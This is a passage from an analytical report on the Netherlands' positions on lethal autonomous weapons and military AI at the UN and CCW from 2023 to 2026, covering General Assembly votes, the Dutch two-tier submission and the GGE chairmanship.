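Iran, which also abstained, said that an event had "intentionally" excluded some states, but did not name it. It may well have meant REAIM, given Russia's absence from the summit, although Russia did not mention its own exclusion when it explained its vote. Iran added that regional events did not belong in a global document, an objection that applies to the meetings in Costa Rica and in Trinidad and Tobago. The paragraph only acknowledges the summit and does not adopt its conclusions, though a government could understandably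 object to the Assembly praising a meeting that some of its members could not attend.

Egypt supported every paragraph, but its demand that guidelines on military AI explicitly leave room for a ban on fully autonomous weapons is also relevant to REAIM. Egypt did not name the Call to Action, which does not explicitly leave room for a ban. Hoekstra and Ollongren had assured Dutch MPs that the Call was compatible with one, but Egypt wanted that assurance in the international texts themselves, so that other governments could hold the states that wrote them to it. One sentence in a later REAIM text would have been enough, if the endorsing states agreed to it.

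Egypt also defined its two tiers differently from the Dutch. Its second tier covered other military uses of AI, so rules on REAIM's subject would be part of the same system. Both Dutch tiers concern autonomous weapons, and the Dutch treat military AI in general as a separate matter.

### Dutch statements around the vote

The European Union spoke for its members, including the Netherlands, on 23 October, as recorded in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 18th meeting* (2023). The EU supported the two-tier approach and said that humans must exert control over lethal autonomous weapons and remain accountable for decisions to use force. It called the CCW "the relevant forum" and expected results from it. In a separate passage, it encouraged dialogue on military AI, an exchange of best practices and a common understanding of the legal and ethical questions. The Dutch had also treated the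 two subjects separately since 2022.

The EU mentioned neither L.56 nor a treaty in the shortened statement that it read out. It had to speak for governments with different views of the draft. Fifteen of the 27 member states sponsored the draft, but others, including France, Poland, Spain and Sweden, did not. Members could go further in their own statements. Spain endorsed the EU text and then called for a GGE mandate that would set out steps towards negotiating a legally binding instrument. In den Bosch had added national remarks to the EU statement in October 2022, and may have done so again in 2023.

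The Netherlands is not among the 17 states that Reaching Critical Will lists as explaining their votes on L.56. None of the 17 was a sponsor, as expected, since sponsors may not explain votes on their own texts. The Dutch delegation did explain its vote on a nuclear disarmament draft that autumn, speaking also for Belgium, Canada and Norway. Its silence on L.56 is therefore no sign of indifference and does not rule out reservations about the text.

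### What a yes vote meant

On 1 November the Netherlands, South Korea, the United States and Australia all voted for the eleven paragraphs and the whole text of L.56. The other three then explained positions that differed from the Dutch one.

The United States said the time was not right to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument, and Australia agreed. Both thought states first had to clarify how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. They favoured a set of draft articles that seven countries, including South Korea, had submitted to the GGE in March. Both could vote for the resolution without changing these positions, because it mainly asked for a report. The United States thought the report could help the GGE if it was balanced and aimed at progress by consensus.

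South Korea called the GGE the "central and unique forum" for LAWS and warned against "an arbitrary deadline". This probably referred to the appeal for a treaty by 2026, since the draft had no deadline. South Korea also asked for a balance between the benefits and risks of new technology. It said that, as host of the next REAIM summit, it hoped to build a broad consensus on the responsible military use of "artificial intelligence and autonomy".

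Co-organising REAIM evidently did not commit a government to either position on a treaty. In this speech, one of the two organisers promoted the summit while resisting a timetable for rules, which critics could cite to support their fear that REAIM would distract from a treaty. The other organiser had called for a legally binding document in Geneva in May and now sponsored the resolution.

Other yes voters, such as Argentina, Pakistan and Egypt, did want binding rules. So, under certain conditions, did China, which abstained.

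By sponsoring the draft, the Dutch government showed that it wanted the Assembly to take up the subject, whereas a vote in favour could have meant only that it was going along with the majority. Sponsorship is poor evidence of support for a treaty, however, because a government could sponsor the draft without accepting any obligation to negotiate, and Spain, Argentina and Pakistan all wanted binding rules but did not sponsor it. The evidence that the Netherlands wanted a binding instrument in 2023 comes instead from In den Bosch's statement in Geneva that May, five months before Austria submitted L.56.

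## The Dutch position in 2024 and the two resolutions of that year

Resolution 78/241 asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on autonomous weapons. The Netherlands set out its policy in a paper submitted on 26 April 2024, about two months before Ollongren left office as defence minister. The paper, *Submission in accordance with resolution 78/241 on autonomous weapons systems*, still gives the June 2022 letter from Hoekstra and Ollongren as the basis of Dutch policy. It also mentions that the Ministry of Defence was drafting further internal policies on the subject.

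### The Dutch submission to the Secretary-General

The Netherlands described an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select a target and apply force to it without further human intervention. It added that a weapon still counts as autonomous if the human input after activation is "merely nominal". A weapon would therefore still be autonomous if an officer approved each target within a second, without time to check it.

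This description is broad and probably covers a Goalkeeper in automatic mode. The government could use a broad description because it no longer expected the same words to define the ban. The description only identifies the subject, and a treaty would separately define which weapons it prohibits. The Goalkeeper could then count as an autonomous weapon and remain legal, as the ministers had wanted in 2022.

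The submission suggests three categories of weapons for the ban:

- weapons designed to apply force against civilians or civilian objects;
- weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering;
- weapons designed so that a human cannot reasonably predict and control their effects in the circumstances of their use.

The first two mostly repeat existing law, which already forbids attacks on civilians and indiscriminate weapons. The third adds more, and the government gave the example of weapons that can change their own task, goal or rules of engagement without human approval. A drone sent to destroy a radar station would be such a weapon if its software could switch the target to a supply convoy on the way. The Netherlands considers these weapons inherently unpredictable and outside a responsible chain of command, though it wrote only that a ban "could" include them.

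The third category also makes it unclear where the first tier ends and the second begins. The Dutch wording refers to both a weapon's design and the circumstances of its use, so negotiators would have to choose which one determines the ban. If the ban depends on design, a loitering munition that attacks only warships stays legal, and second-tier rules are needed to keep it out of a busy harbour. If it depends on the circumstances, using the munition there might already be prohibited.

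For the second tier, the government listed possible measures, such as limiting the types and number of targets and the duration and area of an attack. States could also require testing, legal reviews, training, an intuitive interface and an operator who knows what is happening in the area. The list is more concrete than In den Bosch's May 2023 statement, but it contains no figures, so two states could accept it and still disagree on whether a drone may search for targets for two hours or two days. The government also wrote that no single set of measures would suit every weapon.

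The submission does not propose a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Most supporters of a treaty want such a ban, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). The Dutch categories protect civilians, but they would allow an autonomous weapon to attack enemy soldiers if it could do so lawfully and predictably.

The Netherlands wrote that states must prohibit the first tier through a legally binding instrument, preferably a new CCW protocol. The word "preferably" leaves room for a treaty outside the CCW, but the government did not propose one. It called the GGE the main forum because all relevant actors take part in it. It wrote only that the other weapons "require further regulation", without specifying whether those rules should also be legally binding.

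At the end of the submission, the government called the talks on military AI and on autonomous weapons "complementary and mutually beneficial", arguing that AI enables many autonomous functions in weapons. That is a better argument than the ministers gave parliament in 2023, when they only listed REAIM among their efforts to reach an agreement in the GGE. Agreed methods for testing image-recognition software, for example, could be useful in both sets of talks. But the government did not name any REAIM result that the GGE had used.

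### The Vienna conference and the GGE chairmanship

Austria held a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024, just after the Dutch submission. The conference drew more than 1,000 participants, including officials from 144 countries, according to *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation* (Klare, 2024). They strongly supported regulation but did not agree on how to go about it.

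The Netherlands helped run the conference. Eline Bötger, a senior policy officer at the Dutch Foreign Ministry, moderated the first panel with an Austrian official, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024). The same page lists a Dutch statement from the floor, which may be the speech In den Bosch gave on the second day as chair of the GGE, not for his government.

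In den Bosch became chair between mid-November 2023 and early March 2024, well after he had called for a legally binding document in Geneva. In November 2023 the CCW parties had decided that a representative of the Eastern European Group would take the post, according to the Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW's *Final report* (2023). The Netherlands belongs to a different regional group, so the parties must have changed the arrangement afterwards. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* names In den Bosch as chair for the GGE's 2024 sessions, the first of which opened on 4 March.

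His speech in Vienna shows how the post restricted him. He divided the GGE's legal work into three questions: how existing humanitarian law applies, what practical measures would ensure that states comply with it, and whether states need new law. On the third, he reported that some delegations considered existing law sufficient and others wanted new rules, but he did not take a side, although his government had called for a binding ban four days earlier.

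Austria also published a chair's summary of the conference and invited states to associate themselves with its key points. *Vienna Conference*, an account by Article 36, a British advocacy group that wants a treaty, does not list the states that did so.

A GGE chair has a practical reason for this restraint, because the group adopts its report by consensus. In den Bosch needed the agreement of governments that opposed a treaty, and if he had argued for one from the chair, they could have dismissed his drafts as Dutch proposals. He could still press for speed, and in March 2026 he told Le Poidevin that "we will be overtaken by technological developments" if states waited.

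In den Bosch had already chaired a session when the Dutch government sent its submission, so the chairmanship did not prevent the government from stating its own position. But in November 2024 the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *Working Paper* (2024), written for the annual meeting of CCW parties, referred to "possible measures and regulations" and did not repeat the call for a binding instrument. It described the chairmanship as a role of the Netherlands, not just of its ambassador. The paper is about a page long and covers the CCW as a whole, so the omission does not prove that the new government had changed its policy.

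The post also gave In den Bosch influence, because he wrote the draft that the delegations discussed. He called it a "rolling text" and revised it as the talks went on. The draft followed the two-tier approach, which received broad support at the August 2024 session, according to *Chair’s summary* (In den Bosch, 2024), although some delegations still thought that no new prohibitions were necessary. Its description of an autonomous weapon closely resembled the Dutch one and also included weapons with only "nominal human input". The Dutch may not be responsible for the resemblance, since In den Bosch had drawn on proposals from many states.

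Some delegations wanted to discuss nominal input elsewhere in the text, and In den Bosch left it out of the description he circulated at the end of the session. Others objected that a state could then avoid the rules by adding a token human action. The Dutch submission had included nominal input to prevent this. To keep the talks moving, In den Bosch had to set aside wording that his own government supported.

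In den Bosch later defended this way of working in New York. In a 2025 briefing (*IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*), he said that a legally binding instrument went beyond the group's mandate. He would rather take extra time to reach a consensus than accept a quick result with little support from the main military powers. Hoekstra and Ollongren had argued much the same in 2022, so on the choice of forum, at least, In den Bosch could chair the GGE without hiding the Dutch view.

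### The October 2024 statement

In den Bosch addressed the First Committee on 8 October 2024, three months after Veldkamp and Brekelmans took office. His speech, the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *UNGA 1C*, covered military AI first and then autonomous weapons.

In den Bosch began with REAIM, whose second summit South Korea had hosted in Seoul the month before with Kenya, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. At least 61 countries had endorsed the summit's outcome document. He said it was time to bring the discussion to the UN, and announced that the Netherlands and South Korea would submit a resolution on military AI. A group of fifteen states from different regions had advised them on the draft for months.

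He then said that rapid developments in AI also made it necessary to consider "the appropriate level of regulation" for LAWS. The government had already said what level it wanted in its April submission. He described the GGE's mandate and then spoke as its chair, reporting on the year's two sessions and inviting states outside the CCW to attend as observers. He did not mention a binding instrument or the new resolution on LAWS that Austria was preparing.

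The Netherlands was promoting its own text on military AI and could say what it wanted, while on autonomous weapons it mostly described a process that its ambassador was chairing. A chair who campaigned for one outcome would have been less useful to the talks, so this difference in emphasis does not mean that the government had come to care less about autonomous weapons.

### The two resolutions compared

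The First Committee voted on the two drafts on consecutive days. The table gives the results in the order yes, no, abstain.

| | Resolution 79/62 | Resolution 79/239 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Lethal autonomous weapons systems | AI in the military domain |
| Led by | Austria | Netherlands and South Korea |
| First Committee | 161–3–13 (5 November 2024) | 165–2–6 (6 November 2024) |
| General Assembly | 166–3–15 (2 December 2024) | 159–2–5 (24 December 2024) |
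| Main result | Two days of consultations in New York | A report on states' views |

The Netherlands voted for resolution 79/62, as did South Korea and the United States, according to the UN's roll call. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. The number of yes votes rose by 14 from the previous December, but some or all of the increase may reflect higher participation rather than changed positions, because the number of states that did not vote fell from 26 to 9.

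Abstentions rose as well. India, which had voted no in 2023, now abstained. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine also abstained, although Poland had voted yes in committee the year before. These six eastern European countries have reason to fear Russia, so they may not have wanted to encourage limits on weapons they might need. The other 22 EU members, including the Netherlands, voted yes.

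Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) does not list the Netherlands among the sponsors of the 2024 draft, although the country was an original sponsor of the 2023 text. In den Bosch's chairmanship of the GGE is a plausible reason, since sponsoring a disputed resolution could have made him look partial. But the Dutch government may have had other reasons. Germany and Italy had also sponsored the 2023 text and are missing from the 2024 list, though neither chaired the GGE. Brazil, the Philippines and Switzerland did sponsor the 2024 draft, and by 2025 their diplomats were helping In den Bosch as "friends of the chair".

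### Consultations on autonomous weapons

In resolution 79/62, the Assembly decided to hold two days of informal consultations in New York in 2025, open to all UN members, the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry. The consultations were to cover the Secretary-General's report, including matters that the GGE had not examined in detail. Stop Killer Robots expected these to include ethics and human rights.

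The Assembly took care not to compete with the GGE's work in Geneva. It asked for the consultations to take place after a GGE meeting if possible, and invited the group's chair to explain how its work related to the Assembly's. It also urged the GGE to complete its mandate as soon as possible, preferably by the end of 2025. The Netherlands could easily vote for the text, which supported both its preferred forum and the group its ambassador chaired.

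The text went further than resolution 78/241 in one respect, by noting the Secretary-General's repeated calls for a legally binding instrument "in line with a two-tier approach". The 2023 text had mentioned neither the calls nor this approach. Noting the calls did not amount to endorsing them, and the Assembly did not open negotiations. Human Rights Watch attributes the lack of negotiations to a small number of states, above all the United States, which opposed a negotiating mandate and then voted for the resolution.

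The Assembly also named the Seoul summit as the "Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain Summit", which made clear that its subject was broader than LAWS. The 2023 text had mentioned the summit in The Hague without naming it. Another paragraph in the preamble called for discussions on military AI and on LAWS to complement each other.

### A separate resolution on military AI

Resolution 79/239 was the Assembly's first on military AI, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). *United Nations adopts Dutch AI resolution* (Government of the Netherlands, 2024) traces the resolution to the 2023 Call to Action. This is credible because the states that endorsed the Call had promised to continue international dialogue, and the same two governments organised the summit and wrote the resolution.

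The government also wrote that the resolution laid the foundation for international norms "that countries must follow", which overstates its effect. The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, encourages states to assess the consequences and exchange views, and calls for help for developing countries. None of these provisions obliges a state to give up a particular use of AI.

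The Assembly's main request was for the Secretary-General to report on the opportunities and challenges that military AI creates for peace and security. The report was to summarise states' views and catalogue "existing and emerging normative proposals", meaning rules or principles that governments and others have suggested. The Assembly had not asked for such a catalogue in resolution 78/241. The catalogue could help states see where they agree, though it would not commit them to anything.

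The Assembly separated this work from the LAWS talks by asking for a report with a "specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". It also did so in the preamble, which acknowledged an urgent need to deal with LAWS, in particular through the GGE, and a need for the two discussions to complement each other. This partly meets Egypt's 2023 concern that guidelines on military AI might get in the way of a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The text leaves autonomous weapons to another process but does not mention a ban.

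The separation is not complete, because the preamble also covers AI in weapons and calls for safeguards that include human judgement and control over the use of force. Software that recommends targets to an officer who studies each one belongs under resolution 79/239, and a drone that attacks without human approval belongs in the LAWS talks. A system in which an officer approves hundreds of recommendations without checking them falls between the two. Under the Dutch submission, it would count as an autonomous weapon because the human input is nominal, but the GGE had not agreed on this. Delegates in each set of talks could therefore leave such a system to the other.

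The two resolutions also had different opponents. Russia and North Korea voted against the military AI draft in committee, and Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained, according to the United Nations. China, India, Israel, Türkiye and the six eastern European states that abstained on LAWS neither opposed this draft nor abstained on it. The General Assembly's record of the final vote gives only the totals.

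Critics of REAIM could see this as support for their view that governments find it easy to back a broad text that limits no weapon. The comparison is not conclusive, because resolution 79/62 did not limit any weapon either. But many states wanted a treaty on the resolution's subject, so a government that feared a treaty had more reason to withhold support.

### Developments in 2025 and 2026

Ninety-six states attended the New York consultations in May 2025. That November, the First Committee adopted a third LAWS draft by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The draft called on the CCW parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The Netherlands was again not a sponsor, and the campaign's account does not include the Dutch vote.

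On the same day, the committee adopted a Dutch and South Korean follow-up on military AI (Lee, *Two ROK-led resolutions simultaneously adopted at UNGA 1st committee*). In *UNGA 1C80* (2025), the Kingdom of the Netherlands had proposed a three-day exchange of views for 2026.

The GGE reached consensus in September 2026. The agreed text defined LAWS and was a first step towards possible treaty talks, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reports that the Netherlands welcomed the text as a breakthrough, although it was not binding.

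At the CCW's review conference in November 2026, the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument and have the experts report in 2028, but did not decide whether the instrument would be binding, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The conference did not open formal treaty negotiations, which Russia blocked throughout the week. EU diplomats named South Korea, the Netherlands' partner on military AI, among the states that resisted binding rules.

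According to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 163 states supported a further General Assembly resolution on LAWS, apparently in the First Committee in autumn 2026.
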